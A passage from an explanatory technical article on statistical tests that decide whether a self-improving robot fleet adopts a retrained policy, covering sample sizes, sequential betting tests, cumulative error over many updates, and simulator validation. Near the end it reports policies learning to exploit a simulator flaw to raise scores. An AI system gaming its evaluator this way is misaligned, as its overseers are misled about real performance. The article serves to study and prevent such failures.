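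Both fleets did well. SOP reached success rates of 94% to 98% on its three groups of tasks, and Wang, Li and colleagues report an average score of 95%. But frequent updates don't always help. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tried different schedules with 16 robots that packed phones into boxes. The starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials. Updating the robots every 500 training steps raised this to 86.7%, but updating them every 100 steps lowered it to 75.0%. When only eight robots supplied the experience, the final policy was worse than the starting one on two tasks, including phone packing. With 96 robots, phone-packing success reached 98.3%. The researchers tested each final policy in 120 trials on robots that had not taken part in training. Without such a test, a fleet that updated on schedule could keep a policy worse than the one it started with.

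Researchers were using each new version of a policy before these fleets existed. *RoboCat* (2023) adapted a general robot policy to particular tasks, used the adapted versions to generate more data, and retrained the general policy on the results. The ROBO-COP researchers list it among methods that typically put each updated policy into use. On four tasks, the self-improved RoboCat beat a version trained on the demonstrations alone. That result supports the training method, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether to run a particular new version.

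### What a live adoption test costs

In ROBO-COP's simulated experiments, testing one candidate could use up to 25 of a task's 100 working trials, so testing two could use half of them. On the physical arm, a full test used ten of the 50 learning trials. The robot still attempts its job during these trials, and the fallback can complete some that the candidate would have failed. On the physical task where ROBO-COP rejected its candidate, it succeeded in 44% of the 50 learning trials, one success fewer than the frozen policy's 46%. Across the simulated tasks, it succeeded in 73.2% of its working trials, including those used for testing, compared with 68.7% for the frozen policy.

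The adoption rule permits a larger loss than that. A candidate that lowered task success by exactly 10 percentage points would fail two or three more tasks in a 25-trial test and could still pass. It would then keep failing one more task in ten than the policy it replaced. On a physical arm, a 10-point difference is one trial in ten, which is far too little to distinguish a worse policy from bad luck.

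A candidate can also cause damage as well as fail tasks, and the fallback cannot undo damage already done. Neither formula counts collisions or damage, so a candidate that knocked over other objects while doing the task could still meet both. Testing and retraining also take time. People must reset the physical scene between trials, and work on the task stops while a candidate trains.

Skipping the test still leaves robots exposed to bad policies. If a fleet loads every update, a bad policy can reach all the robots at once and stay there until the next update or until someone notices. ROBO-COP at least limits how long an unproven policy runs and has a replacement ready whose performance is better understood.

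Developers can reduce the number of live tests by screening candidates first. *RACE* (2026) compares the actions a policy proposes with those in recordings of successful trials, and ranks candidates without moving a robot. But the ranking doesn't estimate a policy's success rate or show whether it would recover from its own mistakes, so developers still have to test the top candidate on the robot.

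## How much testing does it take to tell an improvement from luck?

A policy with a long-run success rate of 70% will succeed in at least nine of ten trials about 15% of the time. Approving a change from ten results alone therefore means judging how much of a good score comes from the policy and how much from luck. Statistical methods can quantify this, but they usually require many more trials than robot researchers run.

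### The uncertainty in one success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. An NVIDIA blog post on testing robot policies gives the example of a policy that succeeded in 90% of 70 trials. The interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%, so the policy might fail as often as one time in five or as rarely as one time in 25. With 1,030 trials, the same 90% success rate gives an interval from 88.0% to 91.8%.

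Nearly fifteen times as many trials made the interval only about four times narrower. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. Short tests are very imprecise. *RoboLab* (2026), a paper on a simulated benchmark for robot policies, puts the margin after ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds about 50% of the time, and 19 points for one that succeeds about 90% of the time. After 100 trials, the margins are about 10 and 6 points. According to *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, researchers most often run 10 to 20 trials, but getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 380.

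### What ten trials can detect

A gate usually has to compare two uncertain rates, which is harder than assessing one. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time and a candidate 60%. If each gets ten trials, the candidate will score higher 24% of the time and tie 17% of the time.

If the incumbent's recorded success rate is 70%, ROBO-COP's rule for task success requires at least six successes in ten trials on a physical arm. A candidate with a true success rate of 50% would pass 38% of the time, while one exactly as good as the incumbent would fail 15% of the time. Ten trials are enough to detect a large drop in performance, since a candidate whose success rate had fallen to 20% after retraining would pass less than 1% of the time.

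A stricter gate promotes a candidate only if luck alone would rarely produce such a lead. By convention, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time when the candidate is no better, a limit called the significance level. With ten trials each, nine successes against four meets that limit under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, but nine against five does not.

The stricter gate also misses real improvements. A test's power is the chance that it detects an improvement of a given size. If a candidate raises the success rate from 70% to 90%, the power with ten trials of each version is about 14%, so the gate would miss about six out of seven such improvements.

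Engineers can learn more from the same number of trials by testing both policies on the same starting arrangements of objects. The comparison then depends only on the arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these in the long run, and McNemar's test checks whether it has won more than luck would plausibly explain. Suppose the policies get the same result on 40 of 50 arrangements and the candidate wins eight of the other ten. Its success rate is 12 percentage points higher, but if the policies were equally good, it would still win at least eight of those ten 5.5% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the 5% limit.

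*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives 57 matched pairs as the requirement for detecting a 20-point difference. *PhAIL* gives 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point difference. The survey also describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation. The team hides which policy is running and randomises the order. It did not derive those numbers, and 50 pairs would fall just short of the survey's requirement for a 20-point difference. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

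### False promotions and repeated looks

A false promotion happens when a gate accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. At a 5% significance level, at most about 5% of such candidates should pass, but they can make up a much larger share of the candidates accepted. Suppose a system proposes 100 candidates, ten of which are real improvements, and tests them with 80% power. It will accept about eight of the ten, plus four or five of the other 90, so more than a third of the accepted candidates will be no better than the incumbent.

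The 5% limit also assumes a single test after a number of trials fixed in advance. Suppose a candidate is slightly ahead after 100 trials, so the team runs another 100 and tests again. Each repeat test gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck, and the team stops testing once it passes. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to an inconclusive test and running it again invalidates the test's guarantee.

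Yu used artificial data to measure how often repeated testing promotes a candidate that is no better than the current policy. Both policies had a true success rate of 56.5%, and Yu applied McNemar's test after every 100 trials, up to 1,200. This procedure promoted the candidate in 16.1% of the comparisons, about three times the intended 5%.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Snyder and colleagues built a sequential test, STEP, that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester first sets a limit on the chance of a false promotion and a maximum number of trials. Software then works out, for every score the two policies could reach, whether to stop in favour of one of them or continue. It spreads the permitted chance of error over the planned trials, so that the total across all the checks stays within the limit.

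Sequential testing saves the most trials when the difference between policies is large. On a towel-folding task, a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a version with more training succeeded in 92%. STEP and two other sequential tests would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each policy. But when one VLA put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials and another did so in 76%, all three tests were inconclusive. A comparison of 59% with 68% was also inconclusive. If those were the true rates, Snyder and colleagues calculate that the tester would have to allow about 500 trials of each policy. An inconclusive test doesn't show that two policies are equally good, so a gate also needs a rule for inconclusive results, such as keeping the incumbent.

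A follow-up by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, uses a betting game. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each pair of trials that the candidate will do better. After each pair, the money changes according to

X_{n+1} = X_n × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

where *X* is the gambler's money, *r* is each policy's score from 0 to 1, and ξ is the fraction at stake, also from 0 to 1. With ξ = 0.5, the money grows by half when only the candidate succeeds, halves when only the incumbent succeeds, and stays the same when the policies tie. The gate promotes the candidate if the money reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-promotion rate. For α = 5%, the target is 20. Eight wins in a row would bring the gambler to 25.6. Nine wins and one loss would give 19.2, just short.

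If the candidate is no better, every bet loses money or breaks even on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in such a game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, however long the game lasts. Engineers can therefore check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. The method can also change the stake as results come in, provided it sets each stake before the next result is known. As printed, the paper's theorem limits the chance that a policy is no better, given that it was promoted, but the proof limits the chance that a policy is promoted, given that it is no better. These two chances can be far apart, as in the earlier example of 100 candidates.

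The scores can include partial credit, which often reduces the number of trials needed for a decision. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed comparisons from the Toyota team on five hardware tasks, with up to 500 trials in all. STEP, which records only success or failure, would have used 376 trials, and the betting test with partial credit would have used 286. On one task, cutting an apple, the betting test reached a decision after 29 trials of each policy, while 50 trials of each were not enough with success and failure alone. However, a policy that usually gets further through a task could still finish it less often, so a gate for a robot that must finish its work should also check how often it completes the task.

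Sequential tests of this kind assume that trials are independent and conditions stay the same, which is easy to violate in a working robot. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory jobs, lets each job start from the state the last one left. If the robot knocks over a box in its first job, it may fail the next nine because of the same box. Counting ten separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, so the paper says analysts should count whole runs or adjust for the dependence between jobs.

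### How the AgenticRobotics gate performed

Yu's system, AgenticRobotics, appeared in August 2026, and a November revision reports detailed measurements of its gate. All of its robot trials took place in simulation. The gate first calculates a margin of error for the difference between two success rates. If a policy succeeds *k* times in *n* trials, then

p̃ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

w = 1.96 × √[p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/(n₂ + 2)]

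where the subscripts stand for the two policies. Adding one success and one failure to each record keeps the formula from treating a short perfect run as certainty. Outright promotion takes a lead of at least 1.5*w*, and the further test for smaller leads is a paired one, such as McNemar's.

This is a high bar. For two policies near 56.5% with 100 trials each, *w* is 13.6 points, so a candidate needs a lead of more than 20 points. An operator can replace *w* with a fixed minimum gain. With a minimum of 8 points, the threshold becomes 12. Yu compared these rules with repeated McNemar tests and two sequential tests:

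| Rule | False promotions when the candidate is no better | Chance of detecting a true 8-point gain | Average trials when the gain is 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 1.5*w*, one look | 0.2% | not reported | 100 |
| Lead of 12 points, one look | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| McNemar's test, repeated looks | 16.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Sequential likelihood-ratio test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

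The rule with the fewest false promotions would also reject most real improvements. By its own formula, a candidate with a true 8-point gain would clear the 1.5*w* threshold only about 4% of the time. The sequential tests detect many more of these gains without a high false-promotion rate, but they need hundreds of trials. That may be acceptable in simulation, but on a real arm, 700 trials of 90 seconds each would take more than 17 hours.

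The low error rates also depend on testing the two policies under the same conditions. When Yu added a disturbance that affected only one policy's results, the tests that update after every trial made false promotions in 11.8% to 50.5% of comparisons. On a real arm, bumping the camera before the candidate's turn could have that effect. Even in simulation, when Yu repeated one evaluation with identical weights and starting arrangements, 22 of 100 trials changed between success and failure, although the total number of successes stayed the same.

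### Picking the best of many scores

The 12-point threshold resulted from a mistake. In one improvement campaign, AgenticRobotics started with a policy that had scored 55% on ten simulated tasks. In the second round, a mixture of several sets of weights scored 63% in 100 trials, and the system promoted it to champion. Later tests measured the champion's success rate at 56.5% over 1,200 trials.

No later version beat the recorded 63%, and the operator stopped the campaign during round 27. An inflated record can also hide real improvements. A new version with a true success rate of 60% would have been better than the champion, but it would usually have scored below 63% and looked worse.

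This kind of error grows with the number of versions tested, because the policy with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good. Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 scores, each from 100 trials, overstates the winner's success rate by 9.8 points on average. If 27 policies all had a true rate of 56.5%, the best would typically score about 66%. A 12-point threshold reduces the overstatement to 5.2 points. Testing the winner again and reporting only the new result removes the overstatement. In one such check, two versions that had scored 48% and 53% both scored 46% in new trials.

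Yu also tested whether measuring helps to choose a better policy, using eight checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in a single training run). Each selection method had access to results on five tasks, and the other five were held out for the final comparison. The last checkpoint succeeded in 60.0% of the held-out trials. Every method that relied on measurements did worse, by 5.6 to 10.0 points on average, with random search at 54.4%, the betting gate at 53.9% and the 12-point gate at 50.0%. The 12-point gate made only about one false promotion per thousand runs, but it did so by rejecting many good checkpoints.

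More trials barely helped. They measured performance on the five visible tasks more precisely, but those tasks favoured different checkpoints from the five held-out tasks. The comparison covers only one training lineage, though, and its last checkpoint happened to be its best. If a policy gets worse late in training, taking the last checkpoint would keep the decline, and a gate could be useful for catching it.

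### Gates that can answer "no solution"

All the gates so far test a candidate by running it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to test one using only records from running earlier policies. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ must be at most δ.

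It first sets aside four-fifths of the records for testing and uses the rest to choose a single candidate. To estimate how that candidate would have performed, it gives each recorded trial a weight:

weight = product over all steps of [π_new(action) / π_old(action)]

Here π is the probability that each policy would choose the recorded action in that situation. If the new policy was twice as likely to choose one action, the trial's weight doubles. The algorithm multiplies each trial's score by its weight, calculates a lower bound on the average, and returns the candidate only if

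average − t × s/√m ≥ ρ₋

where *s* measures the spread of the weighted scores, *m* is the number of test records, and *t* comes from a standard table and grows as δ gets smaller. This is one of three bounds that Thomas and colleagues tried. It assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. The most cautious bound avoids that assumption but needs more data. On Mountain Car, a simulated problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the cautious bound produced a safe improvement from 900 recorded attempts. The least cautious managed with as few as 50. The error rate stayed below 0.6%, well under the permitted 5%.

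The weights are a serious obstacle for robots. If a new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of the 100 actions recorded in a trial, that trial gets a weight of nearly 14,000 and can outweigh the rest. The method also needs to know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and it assumes that the future will resemble the past. Worn gripper pads or a new type of bottle would break that assumption. A robot gate could keep the separate safety test and the "no solution" answer but test the candidate by running it instead of reweighting old records.

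Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended this approach to other kinds of harm. They call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure *g* that is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, and the designer must build an algorithm *a* that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

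where *D* is the data and *a(D)* is the policy that the algorithm returns. For the bottle-packing arms, *g* could be the share of bottles dropped minus 3%. With δ = 5%, the learning process would have at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that drops more than 3% of bottles. That is a limit on how often learning produces a bad policy, so it does not promise that any particular grasp will be safe.

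The researchers tested the approach on simulated insulin dosing for people with diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 runs, and it found improvements using one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution. Neither kind protects against harm that the user didn't define. An algorithm that always returned "no solution" would also meet the safety requirement, so the guarantee doesn't show how often the robot will improve.

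### The risk over a hundred updates

A small chance of error in one test becomes a large one when a robot keeps updating. If α_k is the permitted error rate in round *k*, then over *K* rounds

P(at least one false promotion) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

This rule, called the union bound, holds even if the tests influence one another. With 100 updates and a 5% limit on each, the sum is 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. If the tests were independent and none of the 100 candidates was an improvement, the robot would accept five on average and would have a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

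To keep the total risk at 5%, each of the 100 tests needs a limit of 0.05%. In the betting game, this raises the target from 20 to 2,000, and the candidate needs 19 straight wins instead of eight. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a sufficient number of paired trials in a cautious fixed-size test. To detect a 10-point improvement with 80% power, the formula gives about 1,800 pairs at a 5% limit and 3,240 at 0.05%, so making each test a hundred times stricter takes less than twice as many pairs. Both numbers are still far higher than most physical tests can reach.

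This sum is easy to get wrong. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the risk over *k* rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *k*δ. For 100 rounds with δ at 5%, the original formula limits the risk to 10%, while the corrected one gives 500%, which is no limit at all because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

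A robot that learns for years may have no planned final round. Wu and colleagues suggest giving round *k* an error limit of δ/[k(k+1)], because these limits never add up to more than δ. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045%, and the hundredth about 0.0005%. The gate therefore becomes harder to pass as the remaining improvements are probably getting smaller. Without such limits, errors are common. In an experiment on settings for a numerical program, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes and accepted any change that did better on eight paired tests. At one accuracy setting, 76.5% of the sequences accepted at least one change that was no improvement, though some of those changes had no effect.

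Another approach is to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tried this on language-model agents that answered questions and wrote code. When the agents accepted every update with a higher score, 45.59% of the accepted updates made them worse on average. With the statistical gate, the share was 2.78%. Limiting the share of bad updates may suit a robot whose worst mistake is dropping a bottle, but it is much less suitable for one that could injure someone, because a single bad update could be enough to cause an injury.

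The union bound holds even when tests are not independent, as long as each test's error rate stays within its limit given everything that led to the candidate. Reusing a test set undermines that condition. Suppose the bottle arms test every candidate on the same 50 arrangements. Each decision to accept or reject reveals a little about which policies do well on those arrangements, and the next candidate builds on the accepted policies. After 100 rounds, the system may have adapted to the 50 arrangements without getting better at packing bottles, even if no policy ever trained on them. Wu and colleagues note that new random draws from a fixed set of cases can support a claim about that set, but not about cases outside it.

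Gao and colleagues correct for reuse by requiring more evidence when a test case is likely to have appeared before. Their guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the real bias, and the user has to choose the size of the correction. Using new test cases in every round is safer but requires collecting more of them. Thomas and colleagues describe one version of their method that discards its test data after accepting a policy and another that keeps it. They recommend keeping it because they expect the benefit of a growing test set to outweigh a small bias. That judgement is harder to rely on when a system makes hundreds of decisions with the same data.

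A compromise is to reserve some cases for a single final test. Zhou and colleagues' independent evaluator should be reserved in the same way, because using it for every accept-or-reject decision would gradually leak the information it is meant to protect. AgenticRobotics software keeps one set of cases locked until the end of a campaign. In Yu's test, the final policy scored 53.9% on that set against a target of 70%, and the gate rejected it. The final test had only 100 trials, so the margin of error was still 9.5 points either way.

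## Can a simulator or a learned world model replace trials on the robot?

Kim's simulator could run 700 trials in less than 20 minutes, while a physical arm would take more than 17 hours. Simulated trials can therefore help engineers choose which candidates are worth trying on the robot and reduce the number of real trials needed. They cannot replace real trials, because engineers need real results to find out how wrong the simulator is. A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to depend on the simulator's errors.

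Some simulated trials use a physics program, and others use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, often as video. The policy responds to the generated images as if they came from the robot's cameras.

### What a test suite contains

A test in *RoboLab*, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, starts with a scene, which is a set of objects in chosen positions. People or a language model can arrange the objects. Software then simulates gravity and typically rejects the layout if anything moves by more than 2 cm. A task adds an instruction and a goal, and the tester chooses the robot, cameras, lighting and background. The benchmark runs each policy ten times on each of its 120 tasks, which makes 1,200 trials per policy.

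Varying the conditions shows what a policy depends on, but lighting changes alone would not have revealed two weaknesses in the strongest policy. On two simple tasks, it succeeded at least 90% of the time under every lighting change but only 60% when the researchers moved the robot's wrist camera. Across the full benchmark, vaguer instructions lowered its success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%.

The success check compares the objects' final positions with the goal and can give partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object. But this comparison can miss mistakes. NVIDIA describes a robot that put every plastic bottle in a bin, as instructed, and then added an orange. *RoboLab* therefore also logs wrong-object grasps, drops and gripper collisions.

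A benchmark like this only compares policies with each other. To use it to decide whether a policy is good enough, engineers have to add pass thresholds, such as Kim's limits on drops and collisions.

Engineers can also test candidates on past failures. If an arm drops a wet bottle at work, they can rebuild the scene in simulation and run every later candidate on it. The incumbent should fail in the rebuilt scene too; if it doesn't, the simulation has not captured the cause. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes a related loop, in which failures found in simulation determine what the policy practises next. Once a policy has practised on a failure, engineers can still replay it to check whether the fault has returned, but the replay is no longer a held-out test.

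### Ranking, success rates and dangerous events

*GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models as robot evaluators, distinguishes three things that simulated tests should preserve: the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. Getting one right does not guarantee the others. Imagine four policies for the bottle-packing arms:

| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in simulation | Collisions per 1,000 trials on the robot | Collisions per 1,000 trials in simulation |
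|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 40 | 4 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 30 | 3 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 95% | 10 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It equals 1 when they rise together in a perfect line. In this example, *r* is 1 for both success and collisions, and the simulator ranks the policies correctly. But the simulator shows only half of the failures and a tenth of the collisions. If a gate allowed up to five collisions per 1,000 trials, all four policies would pass in simulation but fail on the robot.

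World models can make this kind of error because they learn mostly from recordings of successful work. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a video of a clean lift. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the scores from a baseline world model roughly followed this line:

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy with a true success rate of 90% would score about 91%, but one with a true rate of 10% would score about 18%. The scores are most inflated for the weakest policies, which are the most important ones to block. The "true" rates in this experiment came from a physics simulator, not a robot.

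Other world models underestimate real success rates. *ViTacWorld* (2026), which also predicts touch, did so by 9.0 percentage points on average and by 26 points for one cucumber-peeling policy. Underestimating is safer than overestimating, but it could make a gate reject good candidates.

### How well simulated scores match real ones

In an influential test of physics simulators, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*). They adjusted the simulated arm until recorded commands moved it along the same path as the real one, then put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Across six policies on one of the robots, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 over three kinds of task.

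Small visual details greatly affected success in simulation. One policy never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of corrected colours. To test whether this sensitivity also appeared on hardware, the researchers wrapped the physical arm in gift paper. The same policy's performance again dropped more than that of a second policy, which had been steadier in simulation.

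Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in performance between that policy and any other it was wrongly ordered against, then averages those differences over all the policies. Swapping two policies that succeed 70% and 71% of the time counts for much less than swapping policies at 40% and 90%. SIMPLER averaged 0.056, where zero is a perfect ranking. Even so, Li and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to replace real evaluations completely.

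*RoboLab* ranked four policies in the same order as a real-world benchmark, although the correlation between the scores was only 0.68. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The real-world scores were ratings from head-to-head contests, so they can't be used to check whether the simulated success rates were accurate.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared simulation with the real robot more directly, using nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated trials across seven tasks and five kinds of change to the objects or scene. Progress through the tasks in simulation closely followed progress on the robot, both overall and under each kind of change. However, all the pairs came from only three VLAs.

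A simulator that agrees with real robots in one laboratory may not do so in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators, including REALM and SIMPLER, with real robots. The simulators' agreement scores were 0.008, 0.241 and 0.679, and the researchers chose REALM as the best substitute. Changing the object within REALM altered the policies' success rates but did not reverse their ranking, so the researchers attributed the disagreement with real robots to the simulators' realism rather than to mismatched objects.

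Learned world models have produced similarly high correlations. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) uses one trained on 381 hours of recordings of a robot clearing tables. The model generates video for three cameras in short pieces, and the policy chooses its next actions from the latest images. The model can also estimate the actions from the video. If the estimates differ too much from the policy's actual commands, the trial stops before the video drifts further from what the robot would do.

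The researchers tested seven versions of one policy, each from 36 or 37 starting arrangements, both on the robot and in the world model. People who did not know which videos were real judged whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly. The reported correlation of 0.929 is based on 21 success rates, three for each version.

That number overstates how well the world model distinguishes versions, because following the instruction was much easier than placing the object. An evaluator that gave every version the same three scores, equal to the real averages for the three criteria, would reach a correlation of 0.76. The world model did better, but its accuracy depended on the task. The correlation was 0.984 for ordinary table clearing and 0.870 for a task with the destinations swapped, which was not in its training data.

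Runway reported a correlation of 0.95 for its world model, GWM-Robotics. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies through 1,450 simulated trials and collected more than 16,000 human ratings of the robot's progress. The simulated results correctly identified the best and worst policies but put some of the other six in the wrong order. The company notes that the study tested how well the model ranks policies, not how accurately it predicts their success rates.

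Eight policies are still very few. By a standard formula, a correlation of 0.95 from eight cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.99. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 from six policies, with a language model judging success in the generated videos. *WoVR+* (2026) reports 0.97 from two policies on three tasks. More trials of the same policies make each success rate more precise, but they don't show how well the simulator would predict a new policy's success rate.

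The policies in these studies also tend to differ widely in ability. Three of the six policies in SIMPLER's main comparison were one model saved near the beginning of training, partway through and at the end. A gate usually compares a candidate with an incumbent that may be only a few points better or worse. Li and colleagues warn that when real success rates are close together, a little noise can change the correlation drastically. None of these correlations measures collisions or other dangerous events. Validating a simulator on those events would take many real trials, since even 300 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of almost 1%.

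### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A modest number of real trials can correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Run the policy on *n* randomly chosen arrangements on the robot.
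2. Recreate the same arrangements in simulation and run the policy on those.
3. Subtract each simulated score from its real partner. The average difference is the correction.
4. Run the policy on *N* further arrangements in simulation only, and add the correction to their average score.

As a formula:

estimated real success = average simulated score over *N* + average of (real − simulated) over *n*

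Suppose engineers test a bottle-packing policy on 100 real arrangements and their simulated copies. The policy succeeds both on the robot and in simulation for 68 arrangements, only on the robot for 2, only in simulation for 12, and in neither for 18. The real success rate is 70% and the simulated rate is 80%, so the correction is −10 points. In 1,000 further simulated trials, the policy succeeds 84% of the time, so the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 74%. This is higher than 70% because the simulated results suggest that the first 100 arrangements were slightly harder than usual.

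The corrected estimate is also more precise. Using the usual bell-curve approximation, its margin of error is 7.4 points either way, compared with 9.0 for the 100 real trials alone. Reaching 7.4 without the simulator would take about 146 real trials, so the simulator replaces about 46 of them, or a little under a third.

This works only if the simulator tends to succeed and fail on the same arrangements as the robot. If the simulator's successes were random, the margin in this example would grow to about 12 points, which is wider than it would be without the simulator. A constant error in the simulator doesn't matter, because the correction removes it.

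Badithela and colleagues measured how much simulation could reduce hardware testing on a real arm. They took a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each calculation used 60 objects with matched real and simulated results, plus up to 700 more objects in simulation. The simulated results narrowed the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of hardware evaluations needed by more than 25%. For a second policy, the reduction was just over 20%. The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same mix as the real ones, but they came from an online library filtered for similar shapes and categories, so the match was only approximate.

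The benefit can disappear after a small change in the test. For the second policy, the correlation between matched real and simulated scores was 0.59 when objects could start in any of four positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulated trials no longer helped. The simulated scores apparently reflected which position was hard, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones.

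*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a newer method that does not need matched pairs. It adapts the betting game from the previous section to estimate a single success rate. An imaginary gambler bets against every possible rate, and the method rules out a rate when the bets against it multiply the starting money by 20. Simulator results set the size of each bet, but only results from the robot change the gambler's money.

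Suppose we test the claim that a policy succeeds 90% of the time, while a simulator predicts 70%. By the method's formula, the gambler's money grows by 72% after each real failure and shrinks by 8% after each success. If the claim is true, these gains and losses cancel out on average. But after 30 real trials with nine failures, the gambler has almost 23 times the starting money, so the method rules out the 90% claim. The success rates it does not rule out form the confidence interval.

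The method can combine many simulators, giving more weight to those that predict the real results well. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the interval but do not make it wrong more often than its error limit allows. A follow-up paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026), tested the method on synthetic data and results from three kinds of robot. Its intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of competing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. These percentages measure interval width, not trials saved, and the comparison left out Badithela and colleagues' method.

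### Searching for failures

An average success rate can hide a narrow set of conditions in which a policy nearly always fails. Kim's ROBOGATE searches for those conditions in two stages. The first simulates 20,000 grasps, 10,000 for each of two robot arms, spread evenly over a wide range of conditions such as object weight, friction and the number of obstacles. The software then divides each condition's range into ten parts and finds the parts where the robot succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time. The second stage simulates another 10,000 grasps with one of the arms in those parts, where a small change in conditions can turn success into failure.

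From the results, Kim calculated how much friction the gripper needs for an even chance of success:

friction needed = (1.469 + 0.419*m*)/(3.691 − 1.400*m*)

where *m* is the object's mass in kilograms. A 0.5 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. Engineers could use such a map to keep heavy, slippery objects away from the robot, or to choose the conditions for its next physical trials.

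The focused search improved Kim's failure predictions only slightly. Given one failed grasp and one successful one, the model trained on the first stage gave the failure a higher risk 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model trained on both stages. The search also targets the point where half of the grasps fail, but applying a gate that requires 92% success means finding where performance drops below 92%. Rare collisions could happen well outside the zone that received the extra trials.

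A search like this deliberately tests difficult cases more often than the robot would meet them at work, so its overall success rate does not predict how often the robot will succeed there. To estimate that, engineers would have to weight each condition by how often the robot meets it. Kim also mapped the weak spots of a scripted controller that stayed the same throughout. Retraining a learned policy could move its weak spots, so engineers would have to repeat the search for each new version.

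### When a policy learns the simulator's errors

Most of the policies in the correlation studies learned from recordings of real robots. *RoboLab* chose policies trained only on real data so that none could have adapted to the simulator. A self-improving system may instead use the same simulator to train a policy and to judge it, in which case training rewards the policy for exploiting any simulator error that raises its score.

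*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes a robot navigation simulator in which a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Policies learned to use this as a shortcut, which did not work on a real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, and it rose to 0.844 after the researchers tuned the simulator's settings.

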